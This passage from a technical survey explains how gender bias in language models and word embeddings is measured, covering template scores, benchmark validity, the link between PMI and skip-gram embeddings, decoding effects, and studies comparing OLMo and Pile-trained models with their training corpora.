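For "nurse", the score is log 3 (1.10) for "she" and log 1/3 (−1.10) for "he", a difference of 2.20 towards "she". For "doctor", it is log 1.5 for "she" and log 1 for "he", a difference of 0.41 towards "she". So "doctor" also leans female by this measure, although the model is twice as likely to write "he is a doctor" as "she is a doctor". This happens because "doctor" raises the probability of "she" above its usual level and leaves the probability of "he" unchanged.

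Like PMI, the correction removes any general preference for one gender, which may be what a researcher wants to find. Delobelle and colleagues note that a test of RobBERT, a Dutch model, instead treated the general preference for male pronouns as the bias.

The score did find associations that WEAT missed. For names or pronouns paired with career and family words, Kurita and colleagues report these effect sizes:

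| Words compared | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log probability score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.81 (significant) | 0.50 | 1.13 (significant) |
| Maths and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85 (significant) |
| Science and arts | 1.25 (significant) | 0.88 | 0.96 (significant) |

This suggests that BERT had learned the associations and that WEAT was a poor way of detecting them. But the new score also linked 80.0% of positive character traits more strongly with "he" than with "she", and 78.9% of negative ones. A stereotype about character should presumably treat good and bad traits differently, so the score may reflect something about the sentence "he is ___", despite the correction.

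Templates can also be unnatural. If a name or "this" is much more likely to fill the gap, a model may give "he" a probability of 0.002 and "she" 0.001. The ratio is 2 to 1, but both words are very unlikely. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) suggests adding the two probabilities to check whether the sum is high. It also found that pronoun scores for 923 professions fluctuated during the training of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, so a score partly depends on when training stopped.

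*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out that the original method works only for masked models like BERT. For a model that predicts the next word, researchers can instead compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" at the start of the next sentence, if the developer makes those probabilities available. *Hurtful Words* (2020) notes that in medicine an unequal score is not necessarily an unwanted bias, because disease rates differ between the sexes.

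### Pairs of sentences

Two popular benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, compare whole sentences. They contain pairs such as "It was his wife's duty to wash the dishes" and the same sentence with "her husband's" in place of "his wife's". A program hides each word in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, so 50% means no overall preference.

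The quality of the test sentences is a problem. In a check reported in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), people approved 80% of the items sampled from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) found that the two benchmarks' gender scores correlated at only 0.33 across BERT, similar models, and versions of these models that other researchers had tried to debias.

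They then repaired or removed faulty items, including one in StereoSet's gender section that contrasted a young grandfather with an old one. The correlation rose to 0.45. StereoSet mostly covers personality traits, while CrowS-Pairs mostly covers behaviour. When the researchers balanced the types of stereotype, the correlation reached 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because the datasets cover different stereotypes. A model may well associate women more strongly with kindness than with washing dishes, and a single "gender bias" score would hide this difference.

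### Counting characters in generated stories

Researchers can measure bias in the text a model generates without access to the model's internals. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story and give the full name of a main character with a stated occupation. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations, in a new conversation each time, which gave 7,950 stories per model. Software inferred each character's gender from the name, and agreed with the researchers' hand labels for 98.8% of 3,000 stories.

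Across the models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up at least 80% in only five. But the order of the occupations was still stereotypical. Every model's ranking from most female to most male matched people's ratings of how masculine each job seems more closely than it matched the US workforce. The average share of women across occupations would not show this, since a model can make most of its characters women and still have a higher share of women among nurses than among mechanics.

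Other studies of generated stories have reached different totals. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that male cues outnumbered female ones by 61% to 39% on average. GPT-4o mini was the most male-leaning model, at 65%, though it wrote mostly about women in the study by Chen and colleagues. That study named an occupation in the prompt and classified the main character, while the 2025 study mostly named psychological traits and measured gender cues in the story. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gap of only about 2% across occupations. Each of these figures depends on the prompts and the way of counting, so none can be taken as the gender balance of a model's stories in general.

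A count of women and men also leaves out characters with no stated gender. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites an audit in which leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided assigning a gender to the subject of an ambiguous story. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, with 70 ungendered characters, 20 men and 10 women. Reporting that a third of the engineers are women would be accurate only for the 30 with a stated gender.

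Gadhia and colleagues also examined how stories portray their characters, which can't be learned from counts alone. They compared their stories about women with those about men, using other language models to score how positive each sentence is, how favourably it presents the person, and how much the stories vary. It can be hard to use the same prompt for every model because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. They therefore gave their base model a first-person description to continue and gave the post-trained versions a direct request. A difference between the base and post-trained results could partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

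### Changing the prompt or the form of the answer

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested how much a prompt's wording affects measured gender bias. They gave six open models descriptions such as "a person with long hair" and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Then they added an instruction or an explicit mention of gender. On average, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another in most of the models. As prompts more closely resembled a bias test, the probability of "they" rose and that of "he" fell. Similar changes to two published benchmarks changed the scores and sometimes reversed the direction of bias.

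Some of this is unsurprising, because asking which "word" comes to mind is a different question from asking which "gendered pronoun" does. Models could also have learned that people write differently when discussing gender; the researchers don't claim that the models know they are being tested. The result is still a concern for benchmarks, because their wording often makes their purpose obvious. Counts of the pronouns that models chose were more sensitive than probabilities. For example, if a model always picks the likelier of two pronouns, a fall in the probability of "he" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes its choices from all "he" to none.

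Measured bias also depends on the answer format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three models on 360 questions from a bias benchmark, presented as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased on open questions. Models more often declined to pick anyone on open questions, which lowers the bias score even if the underlying association is no weaker. In the ratings, strong stereotyped and strong counter-stereotyped answers partly cancelled out, so an average near zero could hide both.

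Those models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests the places that models associate with women and men, found that more complex models were generally more stable across five prompts. All the models it tested still showed significant bias after it pooled the prompts. But not all newer models are stable. In one test in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, models rated scenarios involving the torture or abuse of a woman or a man. Across these four conditions, Mistral Small 4's answers were unstable and GPT-5.5's varied moderately, while Llama 4 Scout averaged 1.00 in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a gender difference only for abuse, where it averaged 7.00 for a man and 1.48 for a woman. For torture, it averaged 7.00 for both.

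### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have methods for measuring things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. In *Undesirable biases in NLP*, Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues use these methods to assess the validity and reliability of bias scores. A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable to the extent that it is free of measurement error. If a score is reliable, two prompts that are meant to be equivalent should give similar results, but the templates and prompts described above often don't.

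Repeating a measurement is harder with a model than with a person. One substitute is to retrain the model from different random starting numbers. Van der Wal and colleagues cite research in which bias scores for static embeddings stayed consistent across such runs, while scores for BERT did not. BERT's inconsistent scores could mean that the scores are unreliable or that the runs produced models with different biases. Further testing of a single trained model cannot show which explanation is correct.

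If two scores both measure gender bias, they should correlate. Delobelle and colleagues found that many metrics did not, although they compared them on only five models, all from the BERT family. They recommended against relying on measures based on embeddings. A valid score should also not be affected by unrelated things, such as grammatical gender. Delobelle and colleagues report that in German, where most occupation words mark gender, the log probability score was very similar for typically male and typically female professions.

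Bommasani and Liang turned these ideas into eight tests. Six concern validity: whether results look plausible, whether the formula fits the definition of bias, whether the score agrees with other credible measures, whether it predicts related facts such as employment, whether it helps answer scientific questions, and whether its use has good effects. The other two check whether human judges agree with each other and how sensitive the score is to settings such as word lists. Their own measures did well, but they also designed the tests. They trusted no existing measure enough for the usual test of agreement, so they checked their automatic text counts against human judgements instead. Employment is also an imperfect point of comparison, since people can think of a job as male even if many women do it.

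Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, reviewed 146 papers that proposed bias measures and found that only a minority discussed reliability. In a quarter of the papers, they could not tell what "bias" meant.

Whether an attempt to reduce bias appears to succeed can depend on the measure. Bommasani and Liang examined eight methods for removing social bias from word embeddings. Every method lowered the score it was designed to lower, but seven made the bias worse by Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

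## Why the two measures should agree in theory, and where the argument stops

A pretrained model learns about gender from its training text, so its bias scores should follow the counts in that text. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that skip-gram with negative sampling, the usual way of training word2vec, trains embeddings to approximate PMI minus a constant. A gender score computed from these embeddings with the right formula therefore equals the difference in PMI. The proof does not cover most published scores, which use a different formula, or newer models, which have a different training objective.

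### From word2vec to PMI

Skip-gram gives every word two embeddings: a word vector w, used when the word is at the centre of a window of text, and a context vector c, used when it is a neighbour. Training mixes each real pair of neighbours from the corpus with k random pairs, and adjusts the vectors so that the product w · c is high for real pairs and low for random ones. The product is the model's estimate of the log odds that a pair is real.

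The best odds for any pair are the number of real copies divided by the number of random copies. In the invented example from earlier, "nurse" occurs 60 times among the 40,000 neighbours of "she" and 40 times among the 100,000 neighbours of "he", and its frequency in the whole corpus is 0.0005. With k = 5, the expected number of random copies of the pair "nurse" and "she" is 5 × 40,000 × 0.0005, or 100.

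| | Real pairs | Random pairs | Odds | Best value of w · c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" with "she" | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| "nurse" with "he" | 40 | 250 | 0.16 | −1.83 |

The two products differ by 1.32, which is exactly the PMI difference for the same counts.

To get the general result, write # for a count, |D| for the total number of pairs, x for w · c and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the probability that a pair is real. For a single pair of words, training maximises

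#(w, c) log σ(x) + k × #(w) × #(c)/|D| × log σ(−x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = #(w, c) × |D| / (k × #(w) × #(c)), and taking logarithms gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Since log k is the same for every pair, it disappears when we subtract "he" from "she":

w · (c_she − c_he) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he) = log [P(w | she) / P(w | he)].

The usual software departs from this slightly because it draws the random neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. If "he" is 2.5 times as common as "she", this moves every word's score 0.23 towards "he", which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.

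The proof also assumes that each product can reach its best value independently of the others, which would take far more dimensions than anyone uses. Levy and Goldberg trained on a Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words with vectors of at most 1,000 dimensions. Their models fell 6% to 39% short of the best possible value of the training objective, and came closer with more dimensions. The objective gives more weight to errors on common pairs than to errors on rare ones, so the fit should be worst for rare pairs.

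Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, found that the products rose by only about 0.70 for each unit of PMI. This is weak evidence because it comes from 21 word pairs in a corpus of about a million words, with 100-dimensional embeddings. If the same slope holds for gendered words, it would shrink the scores without changing their order.

### Word vectors in place of context vectors

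Researchers usually discard the context vectors after training and compare word vectors with each other. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, worked out when this is harmless. Suppose the products fit PMI perfectly and every context vector is the same multiple of the corresponding word vector. Then the projection of w onto the direction from "he" to "she" is

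w · (she − he) / |she − he| = constant × log [P(w | she) / P(w | he)].

The constant depends on the two pronouns but not on w, so projection ranks words exactly as PMI does. Under the same conditions, they proved that removing this projection from the word vectors is equivalent to training on a corpus in which every other word is equally associated with "she" and "he". This result holds only for the pairs used to define the direction, so a word could still be more strongly associated with "policewoman" than with "policeman".

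The condition on context vectors is doubtful. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) found that skip-gram's context vectors point in nearly the opposite direction to its word vectors. If they were exact opposites, the projection would have the wrong sign and "nurse" would come out male. That doesn't happen in practice, so the opposition probably lies mostly in a direction that all words share, which cancels when one subtracts "he" from "she".

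Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared the two sides of their equation, using skip-gram embeddings trained on Wikipedia and counts from the same text. These are the average strengths of the gender association, ignoring its direction:

| Words | In the corpus | In the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly chosen neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 words from stereotyped analogies | 0.253 | 0.450 |
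| 164 words from legitimately gendered analogies, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |

On average, neutral words were about as gendered in the embeddings as in the corpus, but the other two groups were much more gendered in the embeddings. "Nurse" leaned female by 0.190 in the corpus and by 1.047 in the embeddings. "Doctor" also leaned female in the corpus, by 0.135, but by only 0.059 in the embeddings. The corpus figures depend on estimated constants, so their exact sizes are uncertain. But a wrong constant should affect all three groups similarly, so it is unlikely to explain why only two became more gendered.

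Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the growth to second-order similarity. Two words can have similar vectors because they occur together (first-order) or because they share neighbours (second-order). In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) examined which shared neighbours contribute most to a word's gender score. For "nurse", these included "midwife" and "matron" on the female side and "surgeon" and "sergeant" on the male side. The score for "nurse" therefore partly reflects the gender of related jobs, even in passages that never mention a nurse.

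Following the theory, they then estimated first-order association from the word and context vectors together. With skip-gram, the correlation with the share of women in US occupations rose from 0.55 to 0.66 on one list of 40 jobs and from 0.59 to 0.67 on another list of 96. With GloVe, it fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on the first list and rose from 0.39 to 0.42 on the second.

In the 2021 study by Valentini and colleagues, ordinary cosine scores did about as well as PMI on the same kind of test, with correlations of 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe and 0.69 for PMI. This doesn't show that the scores agree about individual words, because two scores can each correlate at 0.7 with a third and still be uncorrelated with each other.

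### What cosines add

A cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, and length depends partly on how common a word is. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "she" and "he". If the vector for "she" has length 2 and the one for "he" has length 2.5, the cosines are 0.50 and 0.40. The word seems to lean female, although its dot products are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, even with a perfect fit, a neutral word gets a WEAT score of zero only if the two gendered words are equally common. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini et al., 2023) uses a 2021 copy of Wikipedia in which "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

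That study tested for the problem by shuffling all the words in Wikipedia, which destroys every association but leaves each word's frequency unchanged. A sound measure should then find almost no gender bias. Cosine scores from both skip-gram and GloVe still showed a male lean in frequent words, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. GloVe also showed a female lean in rare words. PMI leaned slightly male throughout, with no clear dependence on frequency. So part of a cosine difference between a common word and a rare one may come from their frequencies rather than from the contexts in which people use them.

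Cosines may not have a single correct value. For example, the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number in every word vector by 3 and divide the first number in every context vector by 3, all the products w · c stay the same, so the model fits the text exactly as well as before. But the two word vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

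Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that some linear models leave the scaling of their embeddings free, while others have a unique solution. Skip-gram's objective also leaves the scaling free, because it contains only products of word and context vectors, though the training procedure may favour some scalings. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT embeddings understate how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements.

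### Models trained to predict words

A simpler argument covers BERT and models that predict the next word. Pretraining minimises the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually occurred. Suppose the corpus contains a certain context 100 times, followed by "she" 60 times and "he" 40 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" 1 − q, the average loss is

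−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The derivative of the loss is zero when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.6, the frequency in the corpus. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for both exaggerating a stereotype and ignoring it. However, the penalty for a small error is slight, and a model may reduce its loss more by improving other predictions.

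At the optimum, the odds of "she" against "he" are 60 to 40, or 1.5. This matches the female share of the pronouns, not the PMI difference. The two are related by

log [P(she | nurse) / P(he | nurse)] = PMI(nurse, she) − PMI(nurse, he) + log [P(she) / P(he)].

In the "nurse" example, the PMI difference of 1.32 and the last term of −0.92 add up to about 0.4, the logarithm of 1.5. A model's raw probabilities should therefore follow the female share. The log probability bias score subtracts the model's usual preference between the pronouns, so it should follow the PMI difference. A researcher who compares raw probabilities with PMI will find a constant gap even if the model has learned the corpus perfectly.

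The argument works best for contexts that occur often. Most long passages occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, as it does for rare words. In the Wikipedia text that van der Wal and colleagues used, "nurse" occurs 783 times and "receptionist" 66 times. Their model came to associate both strongly with women, but "nurse" much earlier in training. A PMI score for "receptionist" is based only on those 66 occurrences, while a model's score can also reflect what it has learned about secretaries and nurses. If the two scores disagree, the model may have produced a better estimate from little data, or it may have extended a stereotype to a word that doesn't follow that pattern in the text.

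A different problem is that test sentences like "she is a nurse" are rare compared with other mentions of nurses, and a context that never occurs in the corpus adds nothing to the training loss. The model's prediction in such a context depends on how it generalises, which the counts don't determine. Even a perfect model can disagree with a window count, because the count also includes sentences like "she thanked the nurse", where "she" is not the nurse.

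Post-training replaces the target. When developers train a model on example answers, it learns the frequencies in those answers. When they train it to earn high ratings, the target becomes the highest average rating, whatever frequencies that produces. If a story with a female engineer earns a rating of 0.8 and the same story with a male engineer earns 0.7, the model maximizes its average rating by making every engineer a woman. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which weakens this effect. Even so, the loss argument gives no reason to expect the gender frequencies in an assistant's stories to match those in Wikipedia.

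### How decoding amplifies a difference

A model produces probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into text. One common method adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature (T), then draws each word at random. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, a 60/40 split becomes about 64/36.

| Decoding | From a 60/40 split | From a 90/10 split |
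|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64/36 | 96/4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| Always the likeliest word | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Decoding alone can make a model that has learned the corpus perfectly write text that is much more stereotyped than the corpus. A measure based on the model's probabilities does not detect this amplification, but a count of male and female characters in its stories includes it. A temperature T below 1 multiplies every log odds by 1/T, which exaggerates the differences between occupations but keeps their order. Always choosing the most likely word does not preserve the order, because an occupation with a 51/49 split and one with a 99/1 split both become 100/0. Anyone comparing generated text with a corpus therefore needs to know the decoding settings.

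### What the theory predicts

If the count and the model use the same text, the two measures should rank frequent words similarly, though their values may differ. Agreement should be closest for dot products or probabilities measured in contexts that are common in the corpus. It should be weaker for rare words, cosines between words of very different frequency, and unusual test sentences, and after post-training.

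The theory gives a much weaker reason to expect agreement when the text being measured is not the model's training text, because Levy and Goldberg's result and the loss argument both link a model to its own training text. Minot and colleagues compared hospital notes with BERT, and the theory gives no reason to expect bias in the notes to match bias in BERT more closely than it matches bias in BERT's training text.

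## Counting in open training data and checking what the model writes

The theory links a model to its own training text, so testing it on a large model requires access to that text. Most developers don't publish theirs. Exceptions include the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text for its OLMo models, and EleutherAI, which trained its Pythia models only on a public corpus called the Pile. Researchers have counted gendered words in open corpora like these and compared the counts with what the models write or predict. Before post-training, the counts and the models' outputs mostly agree about which occupations lean male or female. They agree less after post-training, and counting words in the post-training text has not yet explained why.

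### Dolma and OLMo 7B

Thaler and colleagues compared their counts for 220 occupations in Dolma with the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of that corpus. They tested three versions of the model: a base version that had only been pretrained, an SFT version that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and an Instruct version that had then gone through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

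The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the other two got requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Each kind had 23 prompts, some of which described the worker as capable or negligent. Each version answered every prompt 50 times per occupation under each of four decoding settings, which comes to about three million responses. A response counted as female or male only if all its gendered words were of that gender.

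In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8%. In most occupations, women were also rarer in the text than in the US workforce. The stereotypical association score (the average distance from an even gender split) changed at each stage:

| | Association score | Average change in female share, compared with Dolma |
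|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

Dolma and the Instruct model have the same score, but Dolma leans male and the model leans female. The figures imply that the average female share across occupations was between 25% and 34% in Dolma, and therefore between 52% and 61% in the Instruct model's responses. Someone who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that post-training had returned the model to the gender balance of its pretraining text.

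The increase in women was also very uneven. These are the changes in female share for some groups of occupations, again compared with Dolma:

| Occupations | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
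| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

Computing rose from about 18% female in Dolma to about 65% in the Instruct model's responses, while construction rose only from about 13% to 23%. So post-training changed some scientific and technical jobs from mostly male to mostly female but left much manual work mostly male. Thaler and colleagues describe the correlation between the female shares in Dolma and in the responses as strong for the base model and moderate to low for the two later versions. The correlation would not have changed if every occupation's female share had risen by the same number of points, so it fell because the shares rose unevenly.

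The published figures for the SFT model don't quite agree. Engineering jobs are about 19% female in Dolma, so a rise of 20.7 points would put them at about 40%, or 0.10 from an even split, but the published score is 0.01. The direction of the change at this stage is therefore more reliable than its size.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its data, because women appear even less often in its responses than in Dolma. Some of the 8.5 points may come from the decoding settings, since three of the four favour likely continuations, which exaggerates the lead of whichever gender is already more common. The two counts also differ because a pronoun near "nurse" in Dolma can refer to someone else, whereas most pronouns in a response that begins with "the nurse" will refer to the nurse. Stray pronouns can make an occupation look less gendered in the corpus than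 it is, which would make the model appear to amplify the bias more than it does.

In a regression, the choice of prompt and decoding setting together explained at most 2.7% of the variation in female share for any version. This small percentage doesn't rule out a meaningful prompt effect, because the female share varies so much between occupations that a prompt could shift every occupation's share by several points and still explain little of the total variation.

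The base and SFT models received different prompts, which also weakens the comparison between them. The SFT and Instruct models received the same prompts, and the average female share rose by about 17 points from the SFT model to the Instruct model. This is better evidence that a particular training stage, here preference training, changed the model's output.

### OLMo 3 after each stage of post-training

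Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Besides the stories described earlier, in which the character's gender was stated, they collected 9,600 in which the model had to choose it. They specified the character's occupation and whether the character had attended university, and told the model to fill in missing details.

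They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a female character are the number of women divided by the number of men, and the odds ratio compares the odds after a given stage with those of the base model. The last two columns translate this into shares for two invented starting points:

| After | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | From 50% women | From 20% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
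| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 37% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 44% |

All three intervals are well above 1, so post-training clearly made female characters more common. The evidence for a further rise after the first stage is weaker because the intervals overlap a good deal. In OLMo 7B, by contrast, preference training raised the female share by about 17 points, nearly as much as the 19-point difference between the base and SFT versions.

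Occupation still mattered far more than the stage of training. Relative to an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. If 80% of the artists were women, about 2% of the carpenters would be, and multiplying the carpenters' odds by 3.14 would raise that to only 7%. There were more women overall, but characters in the most male-dominated jobs were still mostly men, as with the commercial chat models in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*.

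The base versions of the two OLMo models show opposite gender skews. OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than its training data does, while OLMo 3, even before post-training, produced a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of 84 occupations. Differences in pretraining text could explain this, but Gadhia and colleagues did not count gendered words in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus. The prompts may also have contributed, because the OLMo 3 prompt listed gender among the details to fill in, and Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender can change which pronouns a model is most likely to use.

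Gadhia and colleagues did examine the text used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, but most of the 15 occupations leaned male, as did most of a longer list of 284. The overall word count leans the same way as the model's shift toward female characters but seems much too small to explain it, and the occupation count leans the other way. They conclude that neither accounts for the shift.

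That conclusion is reasonable given the two counts they made, but the fine-tuning text could still be the source. Its effect should depend on how it differs from what the model had already learned. Text with a slight female surplus would be a large change if the pretraining corpus had two male words for every female one, but a small change if that corpus was already balanced. We can't tell which is true without a count of the pretraining corpus.

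The occupation count also covered only the users' side of the example conversations. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers, so the gender of engineers in the answers is probably more relevant than their gender in the questions. Even a complete count of the fine-tuning text would not cover the preference pairs used in the next training stage.

Counting characters also misses changes in how the model writes about them. When the prompt stated a gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Fine-tuning increased the variety of stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations and of stories about women by 0.27. After the later stages, the stories about women were not significantly more varied than the base model's. Post-training thus made female characters more common but left stories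 about women less varied than stories about men.

This last difference did not appear when the model chose the gender itself, so a study using only one kind of prompt would have reached a different conclusion about whether post-training affects stories about women and men equally.

### Diseases in the Pile

Training text and model output could match because both reflect the real world. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) addressed this by adding real disease rates to the comparison. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appear near words for three gender groups and six racial or ethnic groups in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus. They treated two words as near each other if both fell within the same window of 50 to 250 tokens.

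To measure the models' associations, they used ten templates such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and averaged the raw scores the model gave to each version. For each disease, the corpus counts and the model scores each produce a ranking of the groups. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

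Suppose three groups rank A, B, C in the corpus and B, A, C in the model. The two rankings reverse A and B but agree on the other two pairs, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings score 1 and fully reversed ones score −1.

The main test used Pythia and Mamba models trained only on the Pile. Chen and colleagues report that the models' associations followed the differences in the corpus, whatever the model's size or architecture, but differed substantially from real disease rates in the United States. The mismatch with real rates makes this stronger evidence for the influence of text than a match between a corpus and a model alone. If the models had picked up the real rates, their associations should have differed from the Pile wherever the Pile is wrong.

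The comparison with reality has limits, especially for gender. Official statistics were readily available for only 15 of the 89 diseases, and only for women and men. With two groups there is only one pair to compare, so τ can only be 1 or −1 for each disease. A disease that affects 51 women for every 49 men counts the same as one that affects 90 women for every 10 men.

Word frequency might also explain part of the match between the Pile and the models. If "men" is more common than "women" throughout a corpus, it may have the higher raw count for most diseases, and a model may give it the higher score in most sentences, even if the model has learned nothing about any particular disease. PMI corrects this weakness of raw shares. The problem could be worse for race, because "white" also appears in "white blood cells". The researchers tried software that separates such uses but abandoned it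 because it was too slow for a corpus this large.

Chen and colleagues also tested models with other training data, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. The groups a model associated with a disease were inconsistent between languages, and post-training did little to resolve this. In the OLMo studies, by contrast, post-training changed the gender balance considerably. The tests are very different, since Chen and colleagues scored fixed sentences about disease, while the OLMo studies counted people in generated text. Developers may also have put more effort into how models portray occupations than into the demographics of disease.

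Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that models handle clinical jargon better when it appears more often in pretraining corpora, but that jargon common in clinical notes is often rare in those corpora. A gender score for such a term may therefore rest on few examples, whether it comes from the corpus or from the model.

### Sentences without gendered words

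In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prefer "he" or "she" in sentences whose other words are equally associated with both. One might expect no preference if a model's gender associations come from its training text. The researchers scored words in the Pile by their PMI with "she" minus their PMI with "he", using windows of ten words. They then chose 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263 and had ChatGPT write sentences that contained them and made sense with either pronoun.

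A sentence passed the filter only if no word in it scored beyond a set limit, such as 0.65 in either direction. The researchers also applied this filter to Winobias and Winogender, two older benchmarks about occupations. At a limit of 0.65, about a quarter of the Winobias sentences passed.

Belem and colleagues called a model neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences without gendered language. For "We appreciate that ___'s here", 22 of the 28 preferred the male version. Lowering the limit on the words' scores hardly changed the results. They conclude that bias does not come solely from gender-related words, and that its source needs further study.

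A fairly simple explanation for preferences towards "he" is that "he" is more common in the training text. A model's raw probabilities should reflect both the PMI difference and how common each pronoun is overall. In a sentence with no gendered language, the PMI difference is about zero, but the difference in overall frequency remains. If "he" is 2.5 times as common as "she" in the corpus, a perfect model should make the male version about 2.5 times as probable, well outside the permitted range of 1.65. In the 2021 copy of Wikipedia, "he" was 3.4 times as common. Removing words with high PMI differences would not change this general preference, which may be why a stricter filter had so little effect.

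This explanation fits the older benchmarks, where the models consistently preferred the male versions, but it can't explain a preference for "she". The filter may account for some of those cases, because it looks only at the most gendered word in a sentence. A sentence with five words that each lean slightly female, with a score of 0.2, would pass. If the words' effects were additive, the total would be 1.0, enough to make the female version 2.7 times as probable (with natural logarithms) before allowing for the general frequency of "he".

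So the experiment shows that removing words with gendered associations leaves a model far from neutral, but not that the models' preferences came from somewhere other than the training text. Whether a preference counts as bias depends on what it is compared with. A preference for "he" can match the corpus exactly and still be unfair in a sentence that could equally be about a woman.

### Agreement and cause

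All of these studies are observational, comparing existing models with existing text without changing either. They can't easily show a cause because large English corpora probably share many stereotypes. Wikipedia, Dolma and the Pile are all likely to refer to nurses as women more often than as men, so the output of a model trained on one may well match counts from the others. The strong correlation between OLMo 7B and Dolma would be better evidence that the bias came from Dolma if OLMo's output correlated less well with a corpus the model wasn't trained on.

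Belem and colleagues rely on this similarity when they apply their scores from the Pile to models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. They argue that the Pile is large and diverse enough to approximate other training corpora. If they are right, counts from one corpus can help predict the biases of many models, though they become less useful for tracing a model's bias to any particular text.

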